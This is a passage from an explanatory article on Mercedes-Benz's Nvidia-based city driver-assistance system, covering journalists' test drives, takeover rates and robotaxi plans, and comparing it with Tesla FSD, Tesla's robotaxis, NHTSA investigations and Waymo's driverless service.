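Regulation can't explain the whole wait. Mercedes-Benz could launch in Germany as late as June 2027, almost six months after the updated rules take effect. The American launch also slipped, although it needed no approval. Edmunds wrote that Mercedes-Benz was taking its time to make sure the system worked properly. That is plausible, but neither Mercedes-Benz nor Nvidia has published test results that would show how much work remained.

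### Momenta in China and Wayve in another model

Dickmann reports that Mercedes-Benz wants the car to behave the same way in China as elsewhere, apart from adjustments to local signs, road markings and traffic customs.

Mercedes-Benz can give drivers the same button and shared steering in every country. Making the cars drive alike is harder, because Momenta and Nvidia have trained their software separately. Both versions might stop smoothly at a red light but react differently to a scooter on the wrong side of the road. Experience from China is therefore mainly useful for judging the parts Mercedes-Benz designed, such as the controls.

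Wayve, the newest supplier, will provide driver assistance in cities and on highways for a car model that Mercedes-Benz has not named on its page about the feature. Dickmann had also ridden in a Wayve demonstration car and found its driving similarly smooth and humanlike, although it had fewer sensors than the Mercedes-Benz.

If Wayve's software does as well in production, Mercedes-Benz could build cheaper cars and would have more bargaining power with Nvidia. For now, Nvidia has the larger role. Zurvas reports that Jörg Burzer of Mercedes-Benz called Nvidia "our most important strategic partner in automated driving".

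### What happened on test drives

Several journalists have tried the Nvidia version, mostly in San Francisco, but the drives were not fully independent tests. Edmunds followed a route that Mercedes-Benz had planned. Bierenkoven drove with a company engineer in the passenger seat, Mercedes-Benz paid for Hogan's trip, and Dickmann's former colleagues at the company arranged the drive in Germany. These three reviews give the most detail:

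| Review | Place and date | Car and driver | Length | Takeovers described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmunds | San Francisco, early pre-release version | Electric CLA, Mercedes-Benz employee | About 50 minutes | 1 |
| Dickmann | Sindelfingen and the A81 motorway, April 2026 | CLA development car, test driver | 1 hour | No number given |
| Bierenkoven | San Francisco, November 2026 | Model not named, the reviewer | 45 minutes | 1 |

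In the Edmunds test, the employee braked because another vehicle cut in close to the front bumper. The car might have braked in time by itself, but the employee couldn't safely wait to find out. Apart from this weakness, Edmunds considered the system ready for release. Mercedes-Benz now plans to release it in 2027.

Bierenkoven took over at a four-way stop with a construction zone. Dickmann's test car had handled roadworks well, following temporary lanes on the A81 even though the old markings were still visible. On the motorway, a car had to find the right lane and stay in it, but at the junction it also had to work out whose turn it was and where it could still drive.

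Edmunds and Bierenkoven describe two takeovers in 95 minutes, or about one every 48 minutes. With so few takeovers, the true average could be anywhere from one every 13 minutes to one every six and a half hours. The software also changed between the two drives. Even one takeover every six and a half hours would be far too many for a car without a driver, though it can be acceptable at Level 2 if the driver reacts in time.

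The cars handled many difficult situations without help:

- In the Edmunds test, the CLA crossed into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked car. Another car was approaching, but Edmunds reports that the CLA had determined there was enough time.
- A scooter rider cut in front of Bierenkoven's car at a junction, and the car responded much as Bierenkoven would have.
- In Mobility Engineering's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System*, the CLA moved over slightly when a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road.

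Reviewers disagreed about the driving style. Gizmodo's *Mercedes-Benz Chases After Tesla's FSD With MB.Drive Assist Pro* described the car as awkwardly slow at four-way stops on an early ride. In November, several journalists found it too aggressive at junctions, according to Bierenkoven, who thought it felt natural. Engineers told Bierenkoven they designed some of this behaviour to keep drivers from feeling that the car was stuck. The engineers may have made the car more assertive after the early rides, but the reviewers' tastes and the traffic also differed. Mercedes-Benz is working on driving modes that would let owners choose a calmer or more assertive style.

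Hogan described a stranger decision. The car was in the leftmost of two left-turn lanes but needed the other one for a turn a few blocks later, so it signalled and started to change lanes before making the first turn. Hogan believed this was legal and fairly safe, but a driver who didn't know the car's plan could have taken it for a mistake.

Shared steering worked well for Bierenkoven. On a street with parked cars on both sides, the car drove close to the centre line. A light push on the wheel moved it over, and it stayed there without further correction.

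These results may not apply exactly to the CLA that customers will use. AUTO BILD's *Was der neue Mercedes-Assistent wirklich kann* tested the city feature in a GLC, not a CLA. The early test cars may also have had a faster computer. CleanTechnica quoted a January description that put its speed at up to 508 trillion operations per second, twice the figure Mercedes-Benz gives now.

The drives also left out some of the hardest conditions. Dickmann's drive took place in sunshine and light traffic, without rain, darkness or crowds of pedestrians. Consumer Reports plans to buy a CLA hybrid and evaluate its assistance features. If the magazine can add the city feature, testing it in a purchased car on routes the magazine chooses would provide much stronger evidence.

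Crash and recall records can't yet show how safe Nvidia's version is in normal use, because customers were not due to get it until December. Any crashes with the feature in China would involve Momenta's software.

The early-access programmes will be too small to provide a reliable crash rate quickly. If 500 customers each drove 1,000 kilometres a month with the feature, they would cover 500,000 kilometres in the first month. Even if none of them crashed, the true rate could still be as high as about one crash every 170,000 kilometres. Records of when drivers had to take over would be informative much sooner, if Mercedes-Benz published them.

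### The S-Class robotaxi

Private owners of the S-Class are due to get MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, the same Level 2 feature as in the CLA. Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia are also developing a Level 4 version of the S-Class for robotaxi service.

Nvidia and Uber plan to offer rides in this version through Uber's app, but Soares gives no city, starting date or number of cars. Soares describes the version as having an "L4-ready architecture", meaning that the design has the extra sensors and backup computers that driverless operation requires. The companies still have to finish the software, show that it is safe in a defined area and get permission to operate there.

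Mercedes-Benz already has experience with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that takes over responsibility for driving. CBT News reported in May that it let drivers of the S-Class and EQS look away from the road on motorways at up to 95 km/h. According to Bierenkoven, the company has since said it regrets rushing into Level 3, because customers didn't want it at the time. Robotaxis have a clearer commercial purpose because the operator saves the cost of a driver on every trip, which can help pay for expensive sensors. A private owner may use those sensors for only an hour a day.

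### The October 2026 extension

On 16 October, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership to develop the next generation of assisted and automated driving. The partnership combines Mercedes-Benz's MB.OS operating system with Nvidia's Hyperion computer and sensor design, Alpamayo driving software and Halos safety system.

Nordqvist describes Level 4 automated luxury-car services as a development goal of the agreement. Zurvas calls the cars "robolimousines" and quotes the companies' aim of "safe highly automated driving in the next decade". Whether "the next decade" means the 2030s or the next ten years, that timescale is much longer than the one for the feature the CLA is due to get in 2027.

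## How does Nvidia's approach compare with Tesla's?

Tesla's driving software is far more widely used than Nvidia's. In early December 2026, Tesla owners in the United States and nine EU countries could let their cars drive under supervision, and Tesla's robotaxis were carrying passengers in several American cities. Nvidia's comparable feature in the Mercedes-Benz CLA was only due to reach its first selected customers that month. No public data show which system drives more safely.

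### Why the announcement made Nvidia a competitor

Tesla builds its own cars, the computers in them and the software that drives them, which it calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). Nvidia sells chips, software and development tools to carmakers, and it competes with Tesla mostly through them. A driver who wants help in city traffic may soon be able to get it in a Mercedes-Benz instead of a Tesla, and a carmaker can buy a driver-assistance system from Nvidia instead of developing one. Sherwood News described the features planned for Mercedes-Benz cars as comparable to FSD.

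Nvidia and Tesla also compete in robotaxis. Benzinga's *Nvidia Takes On Robotaxis With Chips, Software And Big Ambitions* reported from CES that Nvidia was working with operators to deploy fleets using its chips and DRIVE AV as early as 2027. Xinzhou Wu, Nvidia's vice president of automotive, expected these cars to reach Level 4.

Nvidia also supplies Tesla and, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk wishes NVIDIA luck on self-driving*, is a critical supplier to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tesla has much more at stake in self-driving than Nvidia does. Cars are a small part of Nvidia's business, according to Benzinga, while *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value to autonomy.

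### What Musk and Huang said

Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to the launch in several posts on X. He said he was "not losing any sleep" over Alpamayo and hoped it would succeed, Asianet Newsable reported on 6 January. He also said Tesla was already doing the same thing. In another post, he predicted that Nvidia would easily reach 99% but find the long tail "super hard to solve", according to Teslarati's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains difference between Tesla FSD and Alpamayo*.

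Musk said Alpamayo was "maybe a competitive pressure on Tesla in 5 or 6 years, but probably longer", as quoted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He expected this delay because any such system would take "many years" to drive better than a human, and established carmakers would then need several more years to build the cameras and computers into their cars at scale. CBT News' *Tesla CEO Musk shrugs off Nvidia's autonomous push unveiled at CES* dates the estimate to Tuesday, 6 January.

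Jensen Huang was much more complimentary. In a question-and-answer session at CES, he called FSD "world-class" and "100% state-of-the-art", praised Tesla's data collection and simulation, and said he used the system himself. According to Teslamagz, he told Bloomberg around the same time that Tesla had "the most advanced autonomous vehicle stack in the world".

Huang said the main difference was the business model: "Nvidia doesn't build self-driving cars. We build the full stack so others can." Carmakers can use as much or as little of Nvidia's technology as they want. In his keynote, however, he had called the CLA "the first AV car from NVIDIA".

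Both men had commercial reasons for what they said. Musk had shareholders to reassure, and Huang was talking about a customer. Huang's praise is good evidence that he respects Tesla's engineering, but it doesn't measure how safely FSD drives.

### How investors and analysts reacted

Tesla's shares were down only 0.2% before the market opened on 6 January, the day after Nvidia's announcement, but fell about 3% during the day. Invezz's *Tesla stock down 3% today* (2026) linked the fall to Nvidia's plans and also named falling European deliveries as a source of pressure. On 2 January, Tesla had reported 418,227 deliveries worldwide for the fourth quarter of 2025, a 16% drop, and its shares fell about 2% that day, according to Morningstar's *Tesla*. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the 6 January fall was due to Nvidia.

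Some of the concern also rested on a misunderstanding. Invezz cited interest in Alpamayo from Uber, Lucid and JLR as a reason to expect Level 4 cars sooner, but none of the three had announced a car using it at the time.

Analysts were more interested in what the launch meant for other carmakers. S&P Global's *Nvidia Alpamayo democratizes autonomy and shifts value away from in-house stacks* says a shared platform lets carmakers move faster, but they may give up control over what makes their cars different. TechInsights' *One-Two Punch of NVIDIA's Alpamayo and Rubin Could Accelerate AV Deployment* (2026) asked whether training models faster in the cloud would get cars onto the road faster. Faster training hasn't prevented delays for the CLA so far.

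### The two systems side by side

This table compares Tesla's feature for car owners with the one Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have developed. It leaves out the Alpamayo research models because no car on sale runs the published versions.

| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO with Nvidia software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras | 10 cameras, 5 radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors |
| Computer | Tesla's own, in several generations | One Nvidia DRIVE AGX Orin |
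| Training data | Recordings from Tesla's fleet, synthetic data and internet videos | Real and simulated driving |
| Reasoning | Used for some detours and parking choices | Not confirmed for the CLA |
| Separate safety system | Huang describes FSD as one large model | Rule-based system runs in parallel |
| Price | Subscription | $3,950 for three years, may change |
| Availability | Includes the US and nine EU countries | Early access planned in California, Stuttgart and Munich |
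| Legal level | Level 2 | Level 2 |

Tesla's approval in nine EU countries seems to conflict with Mercedes-Benz's claim to be the first carmaker with an approval for point-to-point assisted driving. The claim could still be true if Mercedes-Benz meant approvals from the German authority or a particular type of approval. Tesla has many more users in Europe. According to Ehsan, Tesla reported more than 100,000 customers in the nine countries in its third-quarter filing.

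Nvidia and Tesla appear to differ less on reasoning than the launch coverage suggested. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said around the time of CES that FSD already used reasoning to change routes around construction and to choose parking, and that more would follow. That doesn't establish whether FSD produces written reasons, as Alpamayo does. Huang told Bloomberg that the debate about reasoning was secondary once a company had committed to end-to-end AI.

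The companies' disclosures limit how well their safety systems can be compared. A single end-to-end model can learn to avoid collisions without a second system, and Nvidia hasn't published how often its second system steps in.

### Full Self-Driving version 15

Tesla began giving early-access users version 15 of FSD in November 2026. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* lists better detection of potholes, debris and small animals among the promised improvements. The car should also avoid deep standing water, a rare hazard that is hard to break down into familiar pieces. It learns from the routes other Teslas take at the start and end of a trip.

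Tesla's main safety claim for this version is a 25-fold drop in critical interventions, when a driver has to prevent something dangerous. As Nedelea points out, Tesla doesn't give the starting figure or the driving conditions. The drop could be from one intervention every 100 miles to one every 2,500, which is still far too often for a car without a driver, or from one every 4,000 miles to one every 100,000.

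There are still few independent reports on the new version. Sawyer Merritt, who posts videos about Tesla, drove with it for about 25 minutes and found it more cautious around pedestrians than version 14. In one parking lot, the car braked for someone running across its path before Merritt had seen them. Reviewers of the Mercedes-Benz system also reported impressive moments, and two takeovers in 95 minutes. The drives were on different routes and in different traffic, so they can't show which system is better.

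### Robotaxis and driving without supervision

On 21 October, Elluswamy said unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that owners will add their cars to the robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages, and that the cars will drive themselves only where that service already operates.

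On 3 December, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year", though at the same meeting he urged caution about expansion. Even if the software were ready, each country would still have to allow it. Musk has made similar promises to FSD buyers since 2016.

In October, Tesla's robotaxi service covered parts of six American metropolitan areas. Lambert says most of the zones are small and the cars keep to slower roads, largely avoiding highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still has a safety driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California's vehicle authority the data it requires for anything above Level 2.

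Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites an estimate by the website Robotaxi Tracker that Tesla's robotaxi fleet has grown to more than 1,300 vehicles. The fleet includes ordinary Model Ys and the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab operates in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on 10 December. Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that this total may include miles driven with a safety driver or in testing before the paid service began.

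Private buyers can also order a Cybercab. Its software costs $299 a month, according to *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026). That is almost $3,600 a year, compared with about $1,300 for the Mercedes-Benz feature at its announced price. But the Cybercab's software replaces the driver, while the Mercedes-Benz feature needs one. The Cybercab also works only inside Tesla's zones, and its owner can't drive it manually elsewhere. Musk expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of the fleet.

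### What the crash reports can show

Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems in July 2026, a monthly record, and four of them were fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The total covers both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system.

The number of crashes is a poor measure of risk without the distance driven. If Tesla owners drove 500 million miles with these systems that month, there was one crash every 2.1 million miles, or one every 4.2 million if they drove a billion. A record number of crashes could mean that the systems got worse, that more people used them, or both.

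Even an accurate crash rate would reflect the driver and the software together. Suppose FSD makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 1,000 miles, and the driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 such mistakes. The car then crashes once every million miles, but without the driver it would crash once every 1,000. A good record at Level 2 is therefore weak evidence that a car is ready to drive alone.

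A report that a system was engaged also doesn't establish that it caused the crash. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported that US National Transportation Safety Board investigators confirmed in July 2026 that a driver had overridden FSD in one fatal crash. In other cases, outsiders can't check whether the system caused the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three further deadly crashes in November but found that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn.

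### Federal investigations of Tesla

The road-safety regulator NHTSA has opened several inquiries. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes the two that cover the most cars, and NHTSA's files describe the two most recent.

| Opened | Vehicles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 2.4 million with FSD | Four crashes in poor visibility |
| October 2025 | 2.88 million with FSD | Traffic violations, such as running red lights: 58 reports, 14 crashes, 23 people injured |
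| 3 September 2026 | About 1,000 Cybercabs | How Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards |
| 9 October 2026 | About 1,000 robotaxis | A petition alleging speeding in active school zones |

The 2025 investigation is the most relevant to city driving. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners also complained that the software failed to recognise traffic lights.

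NHTSA opened the Cybercab inquiry, which is about certification, on the day the car entered service. The car has no brake pedal, steering wheel or conventional mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards don't apply to such a car.

The school-zone case is at an earlier stage, and NHTSA still has to decide whether to grant the petition. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as the petitioner's evidence and records no crashes or injuries.

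Customers have hardly had a chance to use the CLA's city feature, so the lack of similar cases against Nvidia's software isn't evidence in its favour.

### Waymo's driverless service

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a larger driverless service than Tesla. Its cars had covered more than 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Kothari, at least 20 times as many as Tesla's robotaxis had by December.

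By September, Waymo was operating in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), or 13 metropolitan areas by another count. Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in Der letzte Führerscheinneuling's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars. About a third of them are in the San Francisco area, where the service covers over 860 square kilometres.

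On 14 October, Waymo opened its robotaxi service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month, the company added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) of coverage across five areas, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

Official records from California give the best view of demand. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so removing the driver doesn't automatically make a taxi service efficient.

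Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in June 2025, has grown faster from its start than Waymo's did. Waymo needed about ten years for its first 10 million miles and one more year for the next 10 million. But Tesla began with years of experience from FSD and much better AI methods than Waymo had in its first decade.

*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports Waymo's argument that gradually turning driver assistance into full autonomy leads to a "false summit". A false summit is a peak that looks like the top of a mountain until climbers reach it and see a higher one behind. An assistance system that needs help once a month may seem nearly finished to its owner, but a fleet of 1,000 cars with that system would need help more than 30 times a day.

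Waymo has an obvious interest in this argument. Tesla's driverless cars in Texas show that a company can move from driver assistance to autonomy, at least in limited areas. The warning also applies to Nvidia, because DRIVE AV is meant to support both the Level 2 feature and the planned Level 4 S-Class.

### How strong is Tesla's case?

Tesla's biggest advantage is the number of cars that can encounter rare situations. In the earlier example, there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and each happens once every 10 million kilometres. If each of the 2.88 million cars in the 2025 investigation drove 1,000 kilometres a month, together they would cover about 2.9 billion kilometres and meet each kind of event about 290 times. Nvidia's 80,000 hours of recordings would contain, on average, less than one example of each kind.

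Tesla can't use all of those encounters, because a car has to recognise that something unusual happened and send the recording. More data may also bring smaller gains over time, as it did in Nvidia's experiment with a small model. Fleet data are valuable, but they haven't been enough to put Tesla ahead of Waymo, which runs a larger driverless service with a much smaller fleet.

Musk is right that the long tail is difficult, but Tesla faces it too. Electrek notes that he often forgets this in his predictions of when Tesla will achieve unsupervised driving.

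Musk's forecast of five or six years already looks doubtful for driver assistance. The CLA has the necessary cameras and computer, and if Mercedes-Benz keeps to its current schedule, it will sell a direct competitor to FSD in 2027. However, Mercedes-Benz is only one carmaker, and its launch has been delayed. Musk's forecast is more plausible for robotaxis, since the cars for Bolt's planned European fleet won't start collecting data until 2027.

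Building everything in-house lets Tesla design the car, computer and software together, but it also leaves Tesla responsible for old hardware. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* reports Musk's claim that a hardware fault limits HW3, an older Tesla computer, to an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4. About 4 million cars have HW3. A large fleet is less of an advantage if many of its cars can't run the newest models well.

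### How strong is Nvidia's case?

Reasoning is the part of Nvidia's case with the most published research. Nvidia's tests suggest that having the model write out its reasons improves its planned paths somewhat, but the evidence that this makes driving safer is weak. Nobody outside Tesla can run the same tests on FSD because its model is private. Even if Alpamayo clearly outperformed FSD, that would not show how the CLA compares, because the car uses different software from Alpamayo.

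Nvidia and Tesla differ less in simulation than Nvidia's launch suggested, because Huang himself praised Tesla's simulation technology and synthetic data. The difference is that Nvidia gives outsiders a simulator they can use and criticise. This helps smaller developers and researchers, but it doesn't make any particular car safer.

The extra sensors have a sound physical basis, because radar still works in glare or fog, where cameras perform poorly. The four crashes behind NHTSA's 2024 investigation of Tesla happened in such conditions, so the concern is real, but they don't show how many crashes radar would have prevented. Comparing Teslas with Waymo's cars, which use lidar and radar as well as cameras, doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the cars also differ in their software, maps and operating areas. The cleanest test would be to run the same system with and without radar,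 but neither Tesla nor Nvidia has published such a test of its production software.

Sharing the cost of driving software among carmakers could lower its price considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software costs $1 billion a year to develop. A carmaker that sells 500,000 equipped cars a year would have to recover $2,000 from each one. If five carmakers of that size shared the software, the cost would fall to $400 per car, not counting Nvidia's profit and the cost of adapting the system to each model.

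Carmakers using Alpamayo would not necessarily share their data, since each can adapt the models without handing over its recordings. This protects each company's interests, but a rare event recorded by one carmaker may never help the others. Tesla, by contrast, can use an event from any of its cars to improve the software for all of them.

Carmakers can also buy driving software from other companies, such as Momenta, Wayve and Nuro. Nvidia can still benefit when a customer picks a competitor, because Huang named Nuro, the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Waymo among the companies that use Nvidia's technology for the computers in their vehicles.
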